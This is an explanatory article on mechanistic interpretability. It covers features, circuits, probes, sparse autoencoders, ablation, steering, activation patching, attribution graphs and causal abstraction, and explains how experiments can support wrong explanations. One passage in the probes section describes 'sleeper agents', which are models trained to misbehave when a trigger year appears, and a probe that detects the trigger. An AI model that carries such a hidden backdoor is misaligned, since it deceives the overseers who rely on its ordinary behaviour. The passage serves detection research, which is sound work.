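# Whether interpretability can identify control circuits or agents inside language models

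## What do "feature", "circuit", "control" and "agent" mean in a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of its recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure, but the training itself produces the model's computations, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that in almost all cases the developers do not understand them.

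One hope for interpretability is to find the structures inside a model that control its behavior. A further question is whether any of those structures amounts to an agent. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the same terms differently. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. The terms therefore need to be defined first, and understanding them requires some knowledge of how the model works.

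### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary that this token comes next. Ordinary software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer takes many runs.

The dominant design for these models is the transformer. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model has thousands of entries. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and the important fact about it is that layers add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer *l* as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

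*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ₋₁ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and Attnₗ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. MLPₗ is the output of the layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which takes as input *h*′ₗ, the stream after the attention output has been added. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components, so it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. The numbers that the network computes for a given input are its activations.

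Attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses the residual stream to compute a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. The head copies a larger share of the value from positions whose keys better match the query, as measured by their dot product. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" could copy information from the position of "France".

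The MLP handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the prompt above, a competent model gives "Paris" a high probability.

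### Features and directions

In the simplest case, a single neuron with one meaning would carry a feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is high at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Manipulating it would shift the output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

In this report, a feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the activations represent. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it also has a causal effect on behaviour, while Joshi and colleagues apply the word to any subspace of a representation, meaningful or not. The definition used here leaves open whether the model uses the property, because that has to be tested by experiment.

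Researchers have found few neurons with a single meaning. Many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, which is called polysemanticity, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem. (Some recent work does find MLP neurons more readable than this suggests.) The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten has three neurons: the first and second firing together mean "cat", the first and third mean "chair", and the second and third mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, which is no better than using one neuron per concept, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. If "cat" and "chair" occur together, all three neurons fire and "bread" seems to be present too, so the scheme relies on few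 features being active at once.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding such neurons does not prove that superposition caused them.

Researchers who could not interpret single neurons started to interpret combinations of them. A direction is a vector in activation space, and how far an activation extends along it measures the strength of a feature. In a three-neuron toy example from Astral Codex Ten, the average activation for text about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. An activation of [0.4, 0.9, 0.175] extends half as far along that direction, and the second neuron's large value has no effect because the direction has a zero in that position. The model's structure is another reason to prefer directions in the residual stream. The MLP applies its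 nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to study individual neurons, but no operation singles out individual entries of the residual stream, so a feature there may lie at any angle.

The evidence supports the claim that some features are directions, but nobody has shown that all of them are. Researchers can detect many concepts with linear classifiers, and adding a direction to the activations often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Against the claim that all features are directions, Barez and colleagues list representations that combine nonlinearly or spread over several interacting subspaces.

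Researchers must choose a concept, such as "cat", before they can look for its direction. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find directions without that choice. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers then label each dictionary entry by looking at the text on which it is most active. The entries are often much easier to interpret than neurons. But other dictionaries might fit the activations too, and Joshi and colleagues warn that automatic labels can score well even on random structure.

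### Circuits

A feature is something the model represents. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers draw it as part of the model's full computational graph, where the nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features and the edges are the paths information takes between them.

The standard small example is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads in different layers. If a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and, some lines later, "Ada" again, the circuit predicts "Lovelace" as the next word. At "Lovelace", the earlier head writes information about the previous token, "Ada", into the stream. At the second "Ada", the later head gives most of its attention weight to the position with that information and copies "Lovelace" forward as the prediction. Neither head could make this prediction alone. This description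 specifies which components take part, what each one writes, and in what order.

Researchers use "circuit" for two kinds of result. Some look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a dataset of prompts. Others trace how features combine to produce the answer to one prompt, and what they find may not hold for other prompts.

### Five claims of increasing strength

When someone reports having found "the France feature" or "the refusal circuit", the report can mean any of several things:

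1. The information is present in the activations.
2. The model uses it.
3. It belongs to an identified mechanism.
4. It controls behaviour across contexts.
5. It belongs to an agent.

This ordering is specific to this reference, but similar ones have been published. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: correlation, intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) draws distinctions closer to the ones used here: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

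Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have experimented on a direction for "France", so it can serve as the test case. Their paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which gives, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. Astral Codex Ten notes that this France direction is not quite the France feature, because plenty of processing that concerns France never leads the model to produce the word.

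If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the residual stream in some middle layer extends far along this direction, then the information is present there. This is unsurprising when the prompt contains the word "France", since, as Eftekharizadeh remarks of a similar case, a network's early layers make such content trivially readable. It would be more interesting if the prompt mentioned only the Eiffel Tower, but even then presence would only be a correlation. Joshi and colleagues make this point about refusal. If the activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal is decodable there, because something in an earlier layer could be producing both the activations and the refusal.

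To show that a model uses a direction, someone has to change the direction and watch the output. The Anthropic researchers replaced the France component of the activations with the corresponding China component, at every token position across a band of middle layers, and left the rest unchanged. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Anthropic's plain-language account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds the currency. The result is persuasive because damaging the activations might have stopped the model from answering "Paris" but would not have made it give the correct answer for China, "Beijing".

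Other interventions are less specific. Eftekharizadeh tested whether language models draw on a misleading hint when they explain an answer that the hint caused. In the strongest case, he recovered a direction for the hint accurately (*R*² of 0.95), and editing it changed the model's output. But editing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which hint the model was given.

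Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. In another Anthropic experiment, on eight passages of text, the model saw a passage in Spanish and had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway. The word "Spanish" was readable through the lens in all of these tasks. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the language the model named and its choice of a famous author, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic compares the direction's role in that task to a scoreboard, which shows the state of the game without affecting it. The model must also have represented the language in some other form.

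The third claim is about which components do the computation. The France swap shows that some later part of the network takes the direction as input, but it doesn't show which part. To identify a circuit for the capital question, researchers would have to find the attention heads that carry the country from its own position to the end of the prompt, and the components that combine "France" with "capital" to produce "Paris". Removing those components should stop the model from answering correctly, and keeping them while disabling most of the others should preserve the answer. The published France experiment doesn't identify these components. Related prompts with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, provide some evidence about order. Swapping the middle step (spider for ant) took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that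 the model computes the middle step before the answer, but it doesn't show which components compute either one.

The fourth claim is that a structure controls a behaviour, which here means that changing the structure's state changes the behaviour predictably and specifically across many contexts. The Anthropic researchers ran the same kind of swap on countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 trials in total. The intended answer ranked first in 76 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Failures clustered in trials where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap.

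So there is reasonable evidence that the France direction controls short factual completions about a country. The evidence would be stronger if the swap also worked in long documents and with indirect references, and if it didn't change the answers to questions unrelated to France. Either of the third and fourth claims can also be true without the other. Barez and colleagues stress that correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour. They also note that one direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests without being the model's entire representation of refusal.

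The fifth claim is about an agent, meaning a system that selects actions because of their expected effect on a goal and would act differently if those effects changed. A France direction could at most be part of an agent. For example, if a model that books travel represented France as the destination and dropped a flight once it no longer went there, the direction might help to specify a goal. This would still leave open whether the agent was inside the model, because such systems include more than a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes them with the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is the ordinary program that calls the model in a loop, runs its tools and feeds back the results. The whole system could be an agent even if no part of the network was one by itself. In the France experiments, the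 researchers changed which country the model's activations represented but not what would follow from an answer, so the results are not evidence for or against an agent.

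## How does an experiment show that an internal state affects behaviour?

Some methods only read a model's internal state, and others change it, as the France swap did. Joshi and colleagues use a causal hierarchy to sort the evidence. Under this hierarchy, a correlation does not support a claim about what an intervention would do, and the average effect of an intervention does not show what would have happened on a particular input.

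In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The researchers gave verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" their usual causal meaning, so the result measures loose wording and does not show that half of the findings are wrong.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Suppose the property is whether a sentence is about money. The researcher runs the model on many labelled sentences, records the residual stream at one layer, and fits the probe to the recorded vectors. A linear probe computes

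*ŷ* = *g*(*W h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *W* and *b* are the weights that the probe learns, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

A probe may score high accuracy only because it is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. To check this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, which Barez and colleagues call a control task, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. In an invented example, if a probe scored 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones, its flexibility would explain most of the result. A complex probe may also itself compute the property from other information in the activations, so Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works.

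A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded at that layer, but later layers may never use it. A failed probe shows even less, since the model may represent the property in a form that the probe is too simple to decode.

Decodability can still be enough for a useful alarm, even if the model does not use the direction that the probe reads. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. Their probe was the difference between two average activations, one for prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and one for prompts in which it answers "no". The resulting score separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input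 had a more than 99 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe starts from a concept and looks for it in the network. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this approach with reverse engineering, which starts from the network's parts and asks what each one does. Sparse autoencoders serve the second approach. They perform two steps:

*z* = *σ*(*W*ᵢₙ *h* + *b*ᵢₙ)

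*ĥ* = *W*ₒᵤₜ *z* + *b*ₒᵤₜ

Here *z* is a much longer list than the activation *h*, with nearly every entry zero, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. Each column of *W*ₒᵤₜ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of *z* is the strength of that feature. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the total size of the entries in *z*. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*, with *k* often between 32 and 150.

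If the training succeeds, the researcher has a compact description of the activations, though not necessarily the only one. The labels need to be tested separately. Correctly predicting when a feature will be active on new text supports a label such as "legal language", but this is still a correlation.

Researchers can also feed the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much of its performance remains. Barez and colleagues call this measure loss recovery. It is 0 if the model performs as it does with the activations ablated, and 1 if it performs normally. A value near 1 shows that the dictionary as a whole preserves most of what later layers need, but it doesn't show what any single feature does. Researchers have to change the feature to find that out. Methods that turn activations into words, such as the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, have the same limitation.

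### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. The missing activation has to be replaced with something, and the choice affects the result. Zero is the easiest replacement, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a zero activation has no special meaning for the network. They consider the component's average over a dataset slightly more principled. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for studying the models that score answers during training, warns that zero ablation pushes activations outside their normal range by construction. The output may then change because later layers received an unusual input rather than because they lacked the information.

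It is also possible to ablate a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction *w*, the edited activation is

*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

As a made-up example, let *h* = [3, 4] and *w* = [1, 1]. The dot product *h*·*w* is 7 and ‖*w*‖² is 2, so the edit subtracts 3.5 from each entry and leaves [−0.5, 0.5], which has no component along *w*. When *w* comes from a probe, researchers call the procedure amnesic probing. The probe supplies a candidate direction, and the ablation tests whether the model's performance depends on it.

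Barez and colleagues measure the dependence with a necessity score:

necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation / normal performance)

A score of 0.9 means that the model lost 90 percent of its performance on the task, but this is hard to interpret without comparisons. Ablating randomly chosen components of the same size shows how much performance would drop from any damage of that extent. Tests on unrelated tasks show whether the loss is specific, because an ablation that ruins the model's general ability to use language will also ruin its answers about capitals.

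A large and specific loss supports the claim that the behaviour depends on the component, on the tested prompts and with the chosen replacement. A small loss is harder to interpret, since another component may have compensated. Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Certain attention heads supply the name "Mary" after text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When the researchers ablated those heads, other heads supplied the name instead. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of compensation at about 70 percent of the lost contribution, in which case an ablation would reveal only about 30 percent of the original component's contribution.

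### Steering

Ablation takes something out of the activations, whereas steering usually puts something in. To steer a model towards politeness, a researcher can collect activations from polite and rude replies and subtract the two averages:

*v* = mean(*h* for polite replies) − mean(*h* for rude replies)

While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation at a chosen layer with

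*h̃* = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. If the replies become more polite as *α* rises, changing this state changes the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues say that the researcher has found a "control handle".

This does not show that the model normally produces polite replies in the same way. Pushing a car moves it, but that isn't how cars usually move. *α* may be larger than anything that occurs on ordinary text. The direction may mix politeness with formality or length, and any of these could cause the result. Later layers may also respond to the added vector through a route they seldom use otherwise.

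Other tests are needed to show how the model normally operates. On ordinary text, the natural strength of the direction should predict how polite the reply will be. Ablating the direction should make replies less polite, including on kinds of prompt that the researcher did not use to find it. Joshi and colleagues also ask that the effect stay specific and that interventions on the direction combine sensibly with the model's other computations. These tests, like the France swap, would not identify the circuit.

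### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on another input. This makes it less likely than zero ablation or strong steering to push the network into a state it never normally reaches, although mixing two runs can still produce an unusual state.

The method uses two similar prompts that lead to different answers, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To explain the answer "Rome", the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run), replaces one component's output with the saved version, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

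The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the difference between the two answers' scores before the softmax. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the probability of the right answer. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it also adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. But its effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting scores. An increase of 2 in a score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

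Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 in the clean run and by −2 in the corrupted run, which means that "Paris" is ahead by 2. The researcher copies the output of one MLP from the clean run into the corrupted run, and "Rome" now leads by 2.5. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%

The MLP's saved output depends on everything that earlier layers computed on the clean prompt, so an earlier component that feeds the MLP might also restore 75 percent when patched alone. The percentages for several components can therefore add up to more than 100, and the MLP's 75 percent can't be read as its share of the computation. A patch that ruined the model could also appear to restore part of the gap. If it left both answers with equal scores, the difference would be 0, which the formula counts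 as restoring a third of the gap. Checking whether the score for "Rome" rose or the score for "Paris" fell can help detect this.

The components that patching can identify depend on how the two prompts differ. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching between them identifies components that process the landmark or recall its location. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and an Italian version of it would instead locate the representation of the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would make patching locate whatever selects the attribute to recall. Patching does not reveal components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as any that prepare the model to name a place.

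Researchers can copy only the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction, rather than patch a whole component. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can succeed by combining two unrelated directions, one of which is causally disconnected from the output. Researchers can also use path patching, in which only one later component receives the patched value. This can reveal whether component A affects the output through component B, or affects it directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal.

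A large model has too many paths to test by hand. The ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) algorithm works backwards from the output, patching connections one at a time and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold. It runs the model once for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate all the effects from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. These estimates can be wrong when the effect of a change isn't proportional to its size.

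### Necessity and sufficiency

In the Colosseum example, the researcher copied clean activations into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that the two experiments are not symmetric.

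In the same invented example, suppose the researcher copies the MLP's corrupted output into the clean run, and the lead of "Rome" falls only from 4 to 3. That is a sixth of the difference between the runs, although copying the same MLP's clean output into the corrupted run restored three-quarters of it. A second component that supplies the same information would explain this. The table gives the two simplest cases, in which a later component C depends on A and B and the researcher patches only A.

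| How C depends on A and B | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one of them | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

A single experiment can miss parts of a circuit. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words as necessary. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the result of everything before it.

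Researchers also use "sufficient" in a stricter sense, for a whole circuit. They replace all activations outside the circuit with reference values and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues define the sufficiency score as performance under this replacement divided by normal performance. In this test, the circuit has to compute its own outputs. In the Nobel example, the neuron alone would fail because it would receive the wrong input from the head. The head and the neuron together, with the vectors of the two words, would pass.

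Small circuits rarely score perfectly on both counts. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, but they cite no study for the figure. Heimersheim and Nanda would judge a circuit by its size as well as its score. They consider it more impressive to recover 80 percent of the performance with 1 percent of the components than 90 percent with 10 percent.

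Researchers differ on what counts as evidence that a component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda infer necessity from the noising experiment. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a claim that the model would have answered a particular input differently without the component. An average cannot establish this, because an ablation that halves a model's performance could mean that every prompt depends partly on the component, or that half the prompts depend on it completely and the rest not at all. A researcher can rerun the model on a single prompt, but still has to decide what to hold fixed, for example whether backup heads may react. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards establishing necessity in this stronger sense.

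### Attribution graphs

Patching might show that an MLP in layer 12 matters for an answer, but not what its thousands of neurons compute. An attribution graph breaks the computation into features that a person can label and shows how they influence one another on a single prompt.

The first step is to build a replacement model. Barez and colleagues describe a version by Ameisen and colleagues that replaces the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and keeps the attention heads and residual stream. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

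The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt researchers add error terms, each the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. With these included, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that influence later features, but they have no label and the graph does not show what produced them. The graph therefore explains less of an answer when more of that answer depends on error terms.

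The edges come next. The direct influence of a source feature *s* on a later target feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = Σ *z*ₛ (*v*ₜ · *J v*ₛ)

where the sum runs over the layers to which the source feature writes. Here *z*ₛ is the activation of the source feature, *v*ₛ is the vector that it writes at a given layer, and *v*ₜ is the direction that the target feature reads. The matrix *J* describes how something written at the first place arrives at the second, through the residual stream and the attention heads. If the source has an activation of 2 and the term in brackets is 0.4 (invented numbers again), that write adds 0.8 to the input of the target feature.

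This simple multiplication is possible because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt and block influence that would pass through other MLP features. Each edge therefore records only a direct effect. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they attended to particular positions.

The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers remove weak edges and group similar features. For "The capital of France is", the result might show a "France" feature and a "capital" feature that both raise the activation of a "say Paris" feature. The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because it traces the replacement model's calculation. Barez and colleagues warn that transcoders only approximate the MLPs and that the graph may cover only part of the mechanism.

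To test the hypothesis, researchers go back to the original model, with its own MLPs in place. They suppress the "France" feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations, or they add the contribution of a "China" feature. If the graph is right, "say Paris" will weaken and the answer will change accordingly. Seeing both effects would be causal evidence for this chain of features on this prompt. Showing that the model generally finds capitals this way would take graphs and interventions on many more prompts.

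### Causal abstraction

A high-level account of a model describes its computation in terms of variables rather than heads or neurons, as in "the model identifies the country and then looks up its capital". Geiger and colleagues formalised causal abstraction, which is a way to test such an account. The researcher assigns each variable to a part of the network, replaces that part's activation with one from a run in which the variable had a different value (an interchange intervention), and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts. This test is stricter than an ordinary patching experiment, in which any movement towards the other answer counts as an effect.

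*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) includes a small transformer that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The high-level account is that an MLP in the first layer marks whether each token is an "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. For the sequence "x a b c", the final output should be 1/4. Suppose a researcher replaces the MLP's output at "b" with its output for an "x". If the account is correct, the final output should now be 2/4. An output of 3/4 would count against the account, even though the intervention had changed the output.

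The hypothesis also predicts which swaps should leave the behaviour unchanged. If the MLP only marks whether a token is an "x", then its outputs for "a" and "b" should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing tests these predictions by replacing activations with others that are equivalent under the hypothesis and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

Passing these tests supports the account for the variables and inputs the researcher tested. The way the researcher matches variables to activations also has to be reasonably simple. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex matching can make even a randomly initialised network appear to follow a chosen account.

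Explanations of most language models can't be checked against a known answer. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking AI agents to explain 84 small circuits, with 163 components, whose underlying programs were known. For each component, an agent observed its activations, proposed a role, and tested the proposal with ablation, patching or interchange interventions. The best agent chose the correct role from five categories for 79 percent of the components, and the best result for identifying a circuit's overall task was 83 percent. The agents' written descriptions of what each component did were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

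The stronger agents usually began with hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most of their mistakes came during testing, when their plans were incomplete, their code failed or they left hypotheses unresolved. Khan and colleagues also tried the method on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components, including some that were causally redundant. Its answers could be compared only with an earlier analysis by other researchers, because the circuit had no underlying program to check them against.

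## How can a convincing experiment support the wrong explanation?

An experiment can come out exactly as an explanation predicts even though the explanation is wrong. A different explanation may predict the same result, or the intervention may have produced the effect through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

### Several circuits can explain the same behaviour

Consider an invented network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It receives two inputs, *A* and *B*, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons, and the function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero:

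*n*₁ = ReLU(*A* + *B*)

*n*₂ = ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1)

*n*₃ = ReLU(*A* − *B*)

*n*₄ = ReLU(*B* − *A*)

output = *n*₁ − 2*n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄

A network output above 0.5 counts as "yes". When *A* is 1 and *B* is 0, the output is 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. When both are 1, it is 2 − 2 + 0 + 0 = 0.

Suppose one researcher ablates *n*₃ and *n*₄ by setting them to zero. The other two neurons still give the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, so the researcher concludes that the network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two of them. A colleague ablates *n*₁ and *n*₂ instead, finds that the remaining two neurons also give the right answer every time, and concludes that the network checks whether either input is larger than the other. Both circuits get a perfect sufficiency score, even though they share no neurons and calculate the answer differently, and neither researcher can tell from the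 score that the other circuit exists.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. In one network that had learned XOR, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit also had more than 500 valid interpretations on average, because the same neurons could stand for different combinations of logic gates. Starting from an algorithm and searching for the activations that implement it did not produce a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted the network and a single algorithm could fit it in several places. This problem is called non-identifiability, because statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value.

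These networks were tiny and had very few possible inputs. A language model has to respond sensibly to far more inputs, which should rule out many accidental matches. But it also has vastly more candidate circuits, too many to list, so we can't infer from the study how many rival explanations a typical circuit in a language model has.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective equally well. The usual training penalty depends only on the total size of the coefficients, so a "cat" entry with a strength of 2 receives the same penalty as two identical "cat" entries with a strength of 1 each. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the features of the same model reported different results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed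 only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30 percent of their features. An entry that appears in one run may still describe something real, but its absence from another run shows that the dictionary isn't a complete list of the model's features.

### A flexible mapping can do the computation itself

Researchers who test a causal abstraction usually allow only linear matchings between the explanation's variables and the model's activations, although the definition doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

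If every prompt produces a different activation at some layer, a sufficiently flexible matching function can identify the prompt from the activation and then calculate the value that the algorithm's variable should have. When the researcher swaps in a value from another prompt, the function can select an activation that happens to make the rest of the network produce the answer that the algorithm predicts. The proposed explanation then passes the test, even though the matching function has done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

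Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the earlier task of supplying the name "Mary", using language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With flexible matchings, 100 percent of the swaps still produced the output that the chosen algorithm predicted.

Restricting the matching to linear functions avoids this result, but a linear matching would miss any variables the model represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a matching to allow. A researcher can at least fit the same kind of matching to an untrained network. If it scores just as well there, the score on the trained network is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm.

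### A patch can activate an unused route

Three invented neurons can illustrate the patching illusion that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The input *x* is either 1 or −1. On every ordinary input, *a* = *x*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *x*. The output is *c* + 2*b*, so on these inputs the network copies *x* to the output through *c*. Neuron *a* contains the same information as *c* but has no effect on the output. Changing *b* would affect the output, but ordinary inputs never change it.

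A researcher now patches a clean run (*x* = 1) into a corrupted run (*x* = −1), but only along the diagonal direction [1, 1] in the plane of *a* and *b*. The clean values are [1, 0] and the corrupted values are [−1, 0]. Their difference is [2, 0], and its component along the diagonal is [1, 1]. Adding this component to the corrupted values gives [0, 1]. The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as in the clean run.

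The patch used the information in *a* to activate *b*, which the network never does on its own, so the researcher only seems to have found the direction through which *x* affects the output. Copying *a* and *b* completely would have exposed the mistake, because *a* would then be 1, *b* would still be 0, and the output would stay at −1.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, again on the task of supplying the right name. Patching one direction in an MLP removed about 47 percent of the logit difference. When they discarded the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the figure fell to about 14 percent, and patching the whole MLP had little effect. They also connected the illusion to methods for editing a model's facts. An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stores it.

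Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the technical definition, so the proposed test could reject good explanations. They also attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. Their first point is a good reason not to dismiss a direction merely because part of it has no effect on the output. But the explanation of the three-neuron network is still false, even though the patch succeeds.

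The patch does establish a form of control in that network, since changing the direction reliably changes the output. Only the claim about how the network normally works is wrong. That error may not matter to a researcher who just wants to steer the model, but one who wants to explain its past behavior needs to know the normal mechanism.

### Components can compensate for each other

An ablation can also make an important component look irrelevant. Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a later component B makes up any shortfall from 3, so B normally adds nothing. If A is ablated, B adds the 3 instead and the score doesn't change.

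| Ablated | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

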